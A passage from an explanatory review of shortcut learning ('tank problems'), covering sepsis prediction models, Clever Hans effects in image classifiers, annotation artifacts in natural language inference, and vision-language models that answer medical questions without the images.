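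Epic's spokesperson replied in the same article that other organisations had used the model in different workflows and published evidence of better outcomes for patients. This is possible even if the model only repeats what doctors suspect, because an alert might prompt somebody to start antibiotics sooner. An AUC cannot measure that benefit. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues that looked for it and found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) points out that information entering the record after doctors have acted comes too late to help them treat the disease earlier.

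### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can train further on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues evaluated it in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), using 227,091 visits to four health systems that had all done this extra training. They repeated the check that the first version had failed, counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The last column uses a cut-off that catches 60% of sepsis cases.

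| Health system | AUC before sepsis | AUC before the first order | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% |

Excluding the scores after the first order reduced the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.03, so the new model does not seem to depend much on those three kinds of order. When it correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first order, depending on the health system. It also outperformed the first version on the same patients at every site. This substantial improvement matters because more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

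Other traces of care could still contribute to the model's predictions. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports that the second version's inputs include procedures and the medicines a patient has received. The model's scores are also unreliable in the first hour if there is no blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

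A harder problem is that the study's definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, depends on the care patients receive. A patient counts as having a suspected infection only if doctors take a culture and give at least two doses of antibiotics. If the model flagged a septic patient whom doctors never treated, the alert would count as false. The model was also in live use, so an alert could have led a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that made the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis was about as common as before the model arrived, which suggests this did not happen often.

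The definition also dates the onset of sepsis late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and recommended antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patients met Sepsis-3. An alert three hours before the official onset could therefore come four hours after these clinicians would have started antibiotics. This is a good reason to time alerts against the first order, as Wong and colleagues did in their second comparison.

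### Poor calibration and different patients

A sepsis model can also perform badly without relying on a misleading cue. For example, it may be poorly calibrated, which means that its probabilities are wrong even if it ranks patients well by risk. If a model gives a 20% risk to patients who develop sepsis 10% of the time, a hospital can correct this by rescaling the probabilities or moving the cut-off. The second Epic model needed a cut-off of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory to catch the same 60% of cases, so neither hospital could safely have used the other's cut-off.

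False alarms are not evidence of a tank problem either. Most alerts would be false simply because sepsis is rare. At MetroHealth, 1.8% of patients in the study had sepsis, and at the chosen cut-off the model raised no alert for 96% of those without it. Among 1,000 patients, it would flag about 11 of the 18 with sepsis and 39 of the 982 without it.

A different mix of patients can also lower the AUC. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Sepsis is harder to pick out when many patients are seriously ill for other reasons. The second version did best at Emory and MetroHealth, where half of the patients without sepsis left within about five hours. Many of them were probably easy to distinguish from patients with a serious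 infection.

These differences help explain why published AUCs for the first version range from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). The 0.47 comes from Kamran and colleagues, who counted only scores from before the first order. They got 0.87 when they counted every score, so the choice of scores alone changed the AUC by 0.40, more than the 0.36 between the ends of that range.

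## Photographs, text and language models

Tank problems also occur outside medicine, where they are often easier to prove. Anyone can see that text in the corner of a photograph has nothing to do with the horse in it, but judging whether a shadow on a lung matters takes a radiologist.

### Tags, bubbles and boats

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One used Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises small patches of an image. The other was a deep neural network already trained on other photographs. Both recognised horses well in the test images.

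Saliency maps showed that the deep network and the Fisher classifier recognized horses in different ways. For one picture, the deep network's map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher classifier's map highlighted a tag in the lower left corner that named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which distinguished them from pictures of other things. Nobody had reported this before, probably because people rarely look through thousands of training images.

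The team then cut the tag out of some photographs, which greatly weakened the Fisher classifier's "horse" response but had almost no effect on the deep network. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

This is a tank problem because the test images had the tag too, although Lapuschkin and colleagues say that the classifier "overfitted" the collection. In the real world, the classifier would probably lose only part of its accuracy. Four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, and the team found that the classifier also responded to horses with riders and to the hurdles used in show jumping. Their expectation that it would miss horses in the real world therefore seems too strong.

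The deep network also relied on a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the team had padded the photographs at the edges, and in aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue. The network treated blue padding as a sign of an aeroplane, and its output changed considerably when the team padded the images differently. The team had missed this when inspecting saliency maps by hand, but found it with software that groups the maps for a whole category by how the network seems to recognise that category.

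Thomas Dietterich's insect classifier is closer to the tank story, and he describes the mistake in a comment that *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes. His project needed photographs of 54 classes of insects. The specimens were in vials of alcohol, in boxes sorted by class, and student workers photographed one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day, so each class had its own pattern. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects.

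The order of the work was the confounder, since it determined both the insect and the bubbles in each picture. Dietterich advises randomising even if you don't know what you are controlling for. If the students had taken vials from all the boxes in random order, each day's bubbles would have appeared with many classes, so they would have been useless as a cue.

The same essay summarises a 2017 post by Gidi Shperber about a Kaggle competition to identify fish in photographs from fishing boats. A network pretrained on ImageNet seemed to solve the task almost immediately, but it failed on the images the organisers used to score entries. The boat in a photograph was enough to predict the type of fish. This link may have been partly real, because boats that fish in particular waters tend to catch particular species. But knowing one boat's usual catch would not help a classifier identify fish on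 another boat.

### The wolves in the snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately trained a network to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow. They wanted to test whether people would notice the flaw. The example is now popular, but people often retell it as an accident.

The researchers chose 20 training photographs by hand, so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct, but the classifier had labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky.

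Ten of the students trusted the classifier at first, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. The researchers then showed them the same pictures again, along with the parts that had most influenced each prediction. Only three students still trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the snow. Some of this change could have come from seeing the two mistakes a second time, since no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without the explanations. The experiment is good evidence that people can overlook an obvious cue, but it cannot show how often classifiers learn one by accident.

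### Models trained without labels

Tank problems usually involve labels, but a model can learn to depend on irrelevant details before it is trained on any. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for this in several models trained on images without category labels, in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024). A journal published the work in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

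One of their tests repeated the mistake of the early Covid-19 detectors. The team combined 535 X-rays from the Cohen repository with 2,597 from NIH and processed them all with PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. They trained a simple classifier on its output to detect Covid-19. The classifier's accuracy, with equal weight given to patients with and without the disease, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly, but its accuracy on the Cohen images was 75.2%, and it wrongly flagged 40% of the Cohen patients who did not have Covid-19.

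To find out why, the team made a kind of saliency map that shows which features make a model treat two images as similar. For two Covid-19 patients, these were written marks that appeared on both X-rays. The method could reveal such cues even when nobody had recorded where the images came from.

The original CLIP model also relied on text. It treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner. A classifier that used CLIP's output to sort eight kinds of truck had an accuracy of 85.0%, which fell to 80.5% when the team added a logo to every picture. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, relied on the truck itself, but all three responded to the people in pictures of fish and hardly at all to the fish. When the team kept only fish pictures that included people and evened out the number of each kind, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from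 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. These losses are modest, so the models must also have retained a good deal of information about trucks and fish.

Kauffmann and colleagues mainly blame the training method. CLIP learns by matching pictures with captions, and text in a picture often helps it find the match. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise when two crops come from the same picture, which they can do from a person in the middle alone. Training on more pictures of the same kind would still reward relying on these features.

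Their last example is a detector that finds faults in factory products by comparing each new photograph with photographs of flawless items. When the team switched to a better method of shrinking the images, the share of faulty items it missed rose from 4% to 26%. The detector had been relying on fine grain that the new method smoothed away. This only partly resembles a tank problem, because the change lowered the fault score of every item. As with the sepsis models, moving the cut-off might recover some of the missed items.

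### Sentences that gave away the answer

Text can contain similar giveaways. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, using a well-known collection from online discussion groups. Its accuracy was 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects, where guessing would give 50%. Authors' names and details in the message headers had helped the classifier identify the posts. The researchers removed many of these by hand and trained the classifier again. Its accuracy fell to 88.6% on held-out posts but rose to 69.0% on the web pages, so anyone choosing between the two versions by their accuracy on held-out posts would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages.

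The most thoroughly studied cases come from natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) examined two large datasets for this task, SNLI and MultiNLI. The datasets' makers paid workers to read a sentence and write three others, one for each answer. Given a sentence about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock, one worker wrote the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

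The word "not" is a clue that a sentence contradicts the first, because adding it is an easy way to write a contradiction. Workers also often made a sentence vaguer if it was supposed to follow from the first, and added a reason or purpose if it was supposed to be uncertain. The instructions for SNLI may have encouraged this. In their example, two dogs in a field became "animals outdoors" in the sentence that followed, and the uncertain sentence had puppies running "to catch a stick".

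Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. The task is to judge how the two sentences are related, so the classifier should have done little better than always giving the most common answer. The table also gives the accuracy of DIIN, the best of three full models they tested, on all items and on the "hard" ones that the simple classifier got wrong.

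| Test set | Most common answer | Second sentence only | DIIN, all items | DIIN, hard items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 86.5% | 72.7% |
| MultiNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 77.0% | 64.1% |
| MultiNLI, other kinds of text | 35.2% | 52.3% | 76.5% | 64.4% |

The researchers conclude that the full models relied heavily on these clues. The lower scores on hard items partly support this. But a model that used exactly the same clues as the simple classifier would have got every hard item wrong, so DIIN must have used the first sentence as well.

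Other datasets had the same weakness. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), Poliak and colleagues found that models given only the second sentence did better than always guessing the most common answer in six of ten datasets. *IndoNLI* (2021), which introduced an Indonesian dataset, compared test items written by lay writers and by experts. Models that saw only the second sentence scored about 60% on the lay items and much worse on the expert ones, so careful writing can remove some of these clues.

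### Rules based on shared words

A model can also take a shortcut while using both sentences. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", and a model could get this right simply because the second sentence reuses words from the first. "The actor was paid by the judge" contains the same words but does not imply "The actor paid the judge".

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test made of 30,000 such pairs. A rule based on shared words gives the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the other half. The paper tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, which was then one of the best language models. All four were nearly always right when the rule worked. When it failed, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped the person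 acting and the person acted on.

The models had few training examples from which to learn anything better. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples in MultiNLI that fit the broadest version of the rule and only 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of these, the first sentence contained a negation that the second did not, so a model could handle them with another shortcut. Earlier research had found that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects, which suggests that it was capable of the task but had not learned to use this ability. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data made the failures less severe.

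BERT still fails in this way if developers train it as they did then. *UNMASK* (2026) reports an accuracy of 84.6% on MultiNLI but only 9.5% on the HANS pairs where shared words are misleading. A correction that searches the training data for shortcuts and discourages the model from using them raised accuracy on those pairs to 54.3% and lowered it on MultiNLI by less than one point. But the results varied widely between training runs, and 54.3% is close to the accuracy of guessing.

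### How current language models do

Most current language models learn from far more varied text than MultiNLI, so they are less likely to learn the habits of its crowd workers. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tests some of them on text with important words removed. Removing the nouns turns "The actor paid the judge" into "The paid the", and should often make the question impossible to answer. The study measures how much of a model's margin above guessing remains.

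On MultiNLI, the remaining margin was 72% for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT trained on the same dataset. It was between 36% and 56% for three large general-purpose models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Large 3. RoBERTa had the highest accuracy on the complete sentences, at 87.8% compared with 74% to 82% for the other three, perhaps partly because it had learned the dataset's clues along with the task.

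The large models were not consistently better, though. On another dataset, RTE, RoBERTa kept 19% of its margin, and the large models kept between 17% and 48%. On a third, ANLI, all four models kept about a quarter. The scoring method also affects the results, because a model can default to one answer when the nouns are removed. In one case, the share of MultiNLI items that received the most frequent answer rose from 38% to 65%. By raw accuracy, one of the large models kept 22% of its margin, but correcting for this tendency raised the figure to 49%. The study did not use the same correction for every model.

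These results suggest that large models can still exploit clues in the older datasets. However, some of the remaining accuracy may be legitimate, because a "not" or a pair of opposite verbs can be enough to answer a question without any nouns. A model might also recognise a published item from its training. The test does not measure whether current models still follow the word-overlap rules in HANS.

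### Medical questions without the image

Vision-language models accept an image and a written question together. Developers often test them on medical questions, such as a short description of a patient followed by a scan and five possible diagnoses. Researchers have found that the models still answer many of these questions correctly without the scan.

This can happen for two reasons. The description may contain enough information to identify the disease, which makes the question a poor test of vision, but this is not a fault in the model. Or the model may fail to use an image that it needs. To detect the second problem, researchers must use questions that can't be answered from the text alone, or change the image so that a different answer becomes correct.

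Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six models on questions from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA, with and without the images. They then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Each had five options, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of four of the models.

| Model | NEJM, with and without image | JAMA, with and without image | 175 questions that need the image, with and without it |
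|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9%, 67.6% | 86.6%, 82.9% | 66.3%, 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0%, 65.0% | 84.8%, 74.9% | 67.4%, 37.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9%, 67.0% | 84.8%, 82.7% | 61.7%, 37.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9%, 37.3% | 69.9%, 68.9% | not given, 3.4% |

The JAMA questions are a weak test of vision, since GPT-5 lost less than four points without the images. The 175 selected questions are a better test. Every model in the table except GPT-4o still scored above chance without the images, but including them raised GPT-5's accuracy by nearly 29 points, so GPT-5 did use them.

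GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it often refused to answer. Gu and colleagues think refusing may be the more appropriate behaviour. GPT-4o did not refuse every question that lacked an image, since its score on JAMA fell by only one point.

The answer options seem to have helped the models guess. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with answers from unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell from 37.7% to 20%. This counts against simple memorisation, because a model that remembered the right diagnosis should still have chosen it. With the image, the same change raised GPT-5's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%, since the unrelated options were easy to rule out.

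### Swapping the image

Gu and colleagues also chose 40 questions whose answers depended on something visible in the image. They replaced each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct, and left the text unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%.

Gu and colleagues describe this as a collapse that reveals brittle shortcuts, but the figures also show that the models used the images. If GPT-5 had ignored them, it would have kept giving its old answers, which were correct for 83.3% of the original images. It could then have chosen the new correct answer at most 16.7% of the time, but it actually did so three times as often. GPT-5 must therefore have changed many answers to fit the new image, though it failed to change many others. Some of those failures may have causes other than shortcuts, since the researchers acknowledge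 that the new images could be harder to interpret.

### A top score without seeing an X-ray

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on six benchmarks, three of them medical or biological, after removing the images without telling the models. It reports that GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and that the medical benchmarks were especially easy to answer without images.

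This measure exaggerates the problem because it does not subtract the accuracy a model would get by guessing. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scored 70% with images and guessed at random without them would appear to keep 71% of its accuracy. The published counts of correct answers allow a fairer calculation for three of the models on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 medical questions with five options each.

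| Model | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without images | Share of accuracy kept | Share of margin above guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

The figures for Gemini 3 Pro also contradict one of the study's main claims, that every model's accuracy without images was greater than its gain from adding them. On this benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them. The counts for MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, also contradict the claim. They may come from different runs than the averages, but they make the claim less certain.

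Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that could not process images and trained it on the questions from ReXVQA, the largest public set of questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it outperformed all the leading vision-language models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It could only have used patterns in the wording of the questions and options, which makes this a very clear example of a tank problem.

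That result is a fault in the benchmark, and it does not show that other models with high scores ignore the X-rays. To separate the two, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without the image. About a quarter of each benchmark remained. They then tested the three models on the remaining questions with the images:

- On MMMU-Pro, a set of general academic questions, GPT-5.1 fell from 76.0% to 67.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at about 68%.
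- On MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 fell from 65.5% to 41.1% and Gemini 3 Pro from 77.8% to 52.3%.
- On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4% and Gemini 3 Pro from 68.8% to 23.2%.

The models clearly used the images in the academic questions and, to a lesser extent, in the medical ones. On the microscope questions they did about as well as guessing, so their original scores are weak evidence of whether they could interpret the images. The remaining questions may also be unusually difficult, since all three models had failed them without the image. Some may have wording that points to a wrong answer, which would explain a score below 20%.

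Asking a model to guess is a common way to find questions that do not need an image, but it may miss some. GPT-5.1 generally did worse when the researchers told it the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when they asked the question as if the image were there. They think the second approach lets a model use patterns it does not use when guessing openly. They did not examine the model's internal values to test this, and the instruction to guess could have made the model more cautious for other reasons.

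### Tests from later in 2026

*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) proposes testing models with the real image, a blank one, one with shuffled pixels, a similar-looking one and no image. It calls a model visually reliant if its prediction changes when the image is missing or uninformative. That definition is a little too strict for individual questions, because if the text and the image both point to pneumonia, a careful model should give the same answer without the image.

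*MEDLAYXPLAIN* (2026) gave recent models medical images with expert captions and asked for descriptions that a patient could understand. Removing the image slightly improved GPT-5.4-mini's score, while Claude Opus 4.7 became visibly worse at describing the anatomy and the findings. But the caption already contained the expert's interpretation, so GPT-5.4-mini did not need the image for this task. The result cannot show whether it would ignore a scan when making a diagnosis.

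Smaller models can depend on the image more than these results might suggest. In *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), removing the images from four-option medical questions lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B from 53.9% to 36.5%. Two other models fell to 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, apparently because they kept choosing the same answer position.

Removing the whole image may also be too easy a test. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) found that models on general vision benchmarks fell almost to chance without an image, but lost surprisingly little accuracy when the researchers blacked out much of it or blended it with noise. A small part of a picture can be enough to answer some questions, so the result does not prove that the models were using the wrong part.

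A model can also detect that an image is missing and still answer. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) used 60 questions from an Italian state medical examination and replaced the images with blank ones. The model pointed out the blank image in 35 cases but declined to answer in only four to six. When the researchers expressed doubt without giving a reason, the model abandoned 62.5% of its diagnoses with the real image and 51.8% with a blank one, so a user could not tell from how firmly it held to an answer whether it had been given a real image.

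## What the cases share and where they differ

In each case below, a cue raised, or probably raised, a model's score on held-out data but would be unreliable in the model's intended use. The cases differ mainly in what linked the cue to the answer.

| Case | Cue | What linked it to the answer | Would the link hold in use? | How the problem came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks (a story that may be untrue) | Weather | The day of each outing | No | New photographs, in most versions |
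| Insects in vials | Bubbles in the alcohol | Students photographed one class at a time | No | A saliency map |
| Horses | A tag naming the source | About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag | No | Saliency maps, then cutting out and pasting in the tag |
| Sentence pairs | Words such as "not" | Habits of the workers who wrote the sentences | Probably not | A classifier that saw only the second sentence |
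| Covid-19 X-rays | Side markers, position of the shoulders | Positive and negative images came from different sources | Not for markers, partly for position | External tests and edited images |
| Covid-19 recordings | Sounds of cold symptoms | Recruitment exaggerated a real link | Partly | A test set matched on symptoms |
| Pneumonia X-rays | The look of a hospital's images | Pneumonia was more common at one hospital | Only when comparing patients from those hospitals | Scores within each hospital, and samples with altered prevalence |
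| Cancer slides | Stain and scanner | Some outcomes were more common at some sites | Only when comparing patients from those sites | Tests that kept each site's patients together |
| Collapsed lungs | Chest drain | Doctors had already treated the patient | Not for untreated patients | Separate scores for patients with and without drains |
| Skin lesions | Ink and rulers | Dermatologists mark lesions that worry them | Not before a dermatologist sees the lesion | The same lesions with and without ink |
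| Sepsis | Orders for tests and treatment | Doctors already suspected sepsis | Not before doctors act | Scores from before the first order |
| Death from pneumonia | A history of asthma | Patients with asthma went straight to intensive care | Only while they keep getting that care | A model made of readable rules |

### Four kinds of link

The cases of the tanks, insects, horses, sentence pairs and both sets of Covid-19 data all involve accidents of collection. Someone's schedule, choice of sources, writing habits or method of recruitment created or strengthened a link between the cue and the answer. Other people collecting data for the same purpose might not have produced the same link.

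In the pneumonia X-ray and cancer slide cases, prevalence differed between sources. If one hospital treats sicker patients than another, that difference is real and could last for years. A model that recognises the hospital can use the difference to rank patients from different hospitals, but recognising the hospital does not help a doctor compare two patients on the same ward.

Chest drains, ink, rulers and doctors' orders are all signs that a patient has received care. They appear wherever clinicians work, but only after a clinician has suspected a problem or started treatment.

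The asthma pattern is a true association but a poor guide to decisions. It correctly predicted which patients would survive under the existing care, but not which could safely go home. Similarly, a link between biomarkers that occur together in tumours can be real without helping a doctor choose a treatment.

One model can have several of these problems. The hip-fracture detector's images revealed both the scanner and how urgently a doctor had wanted the X-ray. A sepsis model that relies on doctors' orders could also mislead staff who took a low score as a reason to stop looking for an infection.

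### What causal diagrams show about external tests

Castro and colleagues use causal diagrams, in which an arrow runs from a cause to its effect, to show how medical images, labels and hospitals are related. To find the direction of the arrow between an image and its label, they ask whether editing the image would have changed the label. Editing the image would not change a biopsy result, so there the disease causes the appearance of the image. It could change a dermatologist's label of "suspicious", because the dermatologist chose that label by looking at the image.

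Each of the four kinds has a simple diagram:

| Kind | Example | Does an external test expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accident of collection | tank ← day of outing → weather | Usually, unless the new data share the accident |
| Difference in prevalence | disease ← hospital → look of the image | Sometimes |
| Trace of care | disease → doctor's suspicion → ink | Not if doctors had already assessed the test patients |
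| True association that misleads decisions | asthma → intensive care → survival | Not if the new hospital gives the same care |

The day of the outing and the hospital are confounders, because each affects both the cue and the answer. The correlation they create disappears among cases from the same day or the same hospital, which is why the pooled pneumonia network lost its advantage when Zech and colleagues scored it within one hospital. Both effects are necessary, because recognising the hospital would not have helped to predict pneumonia if the hospitals had differed only in their scanners, and the network could not have told their images apart if they had differed only in prevalence.

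Castro and colleagues call a difference in how common the disease is "prevalence shift" and a difference in equipment or technique "acquisition shift". They also describe "annotation shift", in which people label the same image differently in different places. The pneumonia data probably had all three. Mount Sinai labeled images by a looser standard, so the hospital affected the label directly as well as through its patients.

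An external test exposes an accident of collection if the people who collected the new data had different habits. It works less well when the accident is a difference in prevalence between hospitals, because a feature shared by all the images from the new hospital does not affect how a model ranks the patients there.

Ink and drains have no confounder of this kind. A doctor responds to the disease by marking the skin or inserting a drain, which then appears in the image. This happens in every hospital, so neither data from a new hospital nor separate scores for each hospital would remove the correlation. Castro and colleagues give a further reason in their diagram of skin lesions. Patients have a biopsy only if a doctor is suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy results, whichever hospital it comes from, leaves out the lesions that no doctor found suspicious.

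A definition can easily miss shortcuts like the drain. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) interprets shortcuts causally, as correlations that confounders induce. That fits the hospital and weather cases, but a drain is an effect of the disease itself. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) defines a shortcut by its failure outside the training distribution, and notes that the resulting models are less accurate for patients who have not yet had treatment. This definition covers drains if "outside" includes an earlier stage of care and not just another hospital.

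In the asthma case, using the model changes the causal diagram. Castro and colleagues define an intervention as forcing a variable to take some value regardless of its usual causes, which removes the arrows pointing to it. Sending patients with asthma home removes the arrow from asthma to intensive care, which was present when the hospital made its records.

The choice of participants can also create a link. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of 100 infected people and half of 900 uninfected people have a cough, so a cough doesn't help predict infection. A study recruits 40 of the 50 infected people who cough but only 10 of the 50 who do not. It also recruits 45 of the 450 uninfected people who cough and 180 of the 450 who do not. Among the participants, 80% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people have a cough. Castro and colleagues call taking part a collider, because infection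 and coughing both affect it. Recruitment for the British Covid-19 recordings strengthened the link between symptoms and infection in much the same way, although the two were also linked in the general population.

### Why using the cue is the best strategy in training

A model that uses the hospital to predict pneumonia is doing what its training rewards. To see why, suppose that the model has two cues, the appearance of the lungs and the hospital. The odds of disease are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing both cues are

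odds(disease | lungs, hospital) = odds(disease) × P(lungs, hospital | disease) / P(lungs, hospital | no disease).

Now assume that the cues are conditionally independent. This means that, among patients with pneumonia, the lungs look the same on average at both hospitals, and likewise among patients without it. Each joint probability then splits into a product, and taking logarithms turns the products into a sum:

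log odds(disease | lungs, hospital) = log odds(disease) + log [P(lungs | disease) / P(lungs | no disease)] + log [P(hospital | disease) / P(hospital | no disease)].

The last term is zero only if the hospital has no link with the disease. Otherwise, the correct probability for the training data depends on the hospital, no matter how much evidence the lungs also provide.

Most classifiers learn by minimising log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer. If a fraction *p* of similar cases have the disease and the model gives them all a probability *q*, its average loss is −*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *q* = *p*. If *p* differs between hospitals for patients with identical lungs, a model that ignores the hospital must still give those patients the same probability, so its loss is higher than that of a model that uses the hospital.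 The held-out data contain the same link between hospital and disease, so using the hospital also improves the score on the internal test.

In the pneumonia data, the prevalence was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH, so the odds were 0.342 / 0.658 = 0.520 and 0.012 / 0.988 = 0.0121, a ratio of about 43. The evidence from an NIH patient's lungs would have to be about 43 times as strong as that from a Mount Sinai patient's to give the same probability of pneumonia.

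Suppose an X-ray shows a faint shadow that is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. The correct probability of pneumonia would be 84% at Mount Sinai and 11% at NIH. A model that used only the overall prevalence in the two collections, about 10%, would predict 53% at both hospitals. Even without using any information from the lungs, a model could reduce its log loss from 0.33 to 0.22 by learning each hospital's prevalence.

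The factor of 43 probably overstates how much knowing the hospital added to the information in the images. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, and some of that was visible on their X-rays, so the hospital and the visible signs of illness were not fully independent cues. But using the hospital would still have lowered the loss unless the image already contained all the information about the label that the hospital provided.

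In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) apply the same reasoning to chest drains. They argue that ordinary training calibrates a model separately to the prevalence of collapsed lungs among patients with drains and among those without, so when the link between drains and collapsed lungs changes, the model is overconfident about collapsed lungs in patients with drains and underconfident in those without. To correct a probability, they replace each group's prevalence odds with a common value, which amounts to subtracting the drain's term from the sum above.

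### Simple cues can displace complex ones

The sum explains why a model uses a cue that adds information, but not why it would ignore a second cue that is just as good or better. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) designed data to test this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*.

Each example in one dataset had 50 features, and any one of them was enough to determine the class. A single threshold on the simplest feature separated the two classes, while on each of the other 49 the classes alternated in five bands, so a model needed four thresholds. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values between examples, which broke its link with the class. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing, but shuffling all the complex ones had no effect, even in a version with 249 of them. Networks trained without the simple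 feature learned the complex ones and classified every example correctly.

The same pattern appeared with images that each had a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Four standard CNNs, including DenseNet-121, relied entirely on the digit, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

In another experiment, the simple feature was only 95% accurate, while each complex feature was perfect. The networks still used only the simple one and scored about 95% on held-out data, even though networks trained without it reached 100%. Optimal prediction cannot explain this preference, because using the complex features would have lowered the error even on the training distribution.

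Shah and colleagues suggest that misleading cues in real data tend to be simple, which would explain why networks depend on them so much. A bright drain tube is plausibly simpler for a network to detect than the faint edge of a collapsed lung, but we can't confirm this by counting thresholds, which works only for artificial features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because no general definition of a feature existed. They give a rigorous definition and establish the bias, but only for networks with one hidden layer, which are much smaller than those used in medical imaging.

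### A shortcut when the stable cue is enough

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied a case in which both cues were equally simple and the stable one was always right. Each example had 300 numbers. One was the correct answer, +1 or −1. Another was a shortcut, ten times as large (+10 or −10), whose sign matched the answer in 90% of the training examples. The other 298 were random noise. The researchers trained a linear model, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, on 1,000 examples. They then tested it on data in which the shortcut's sign matched the answer only 10% of the time.

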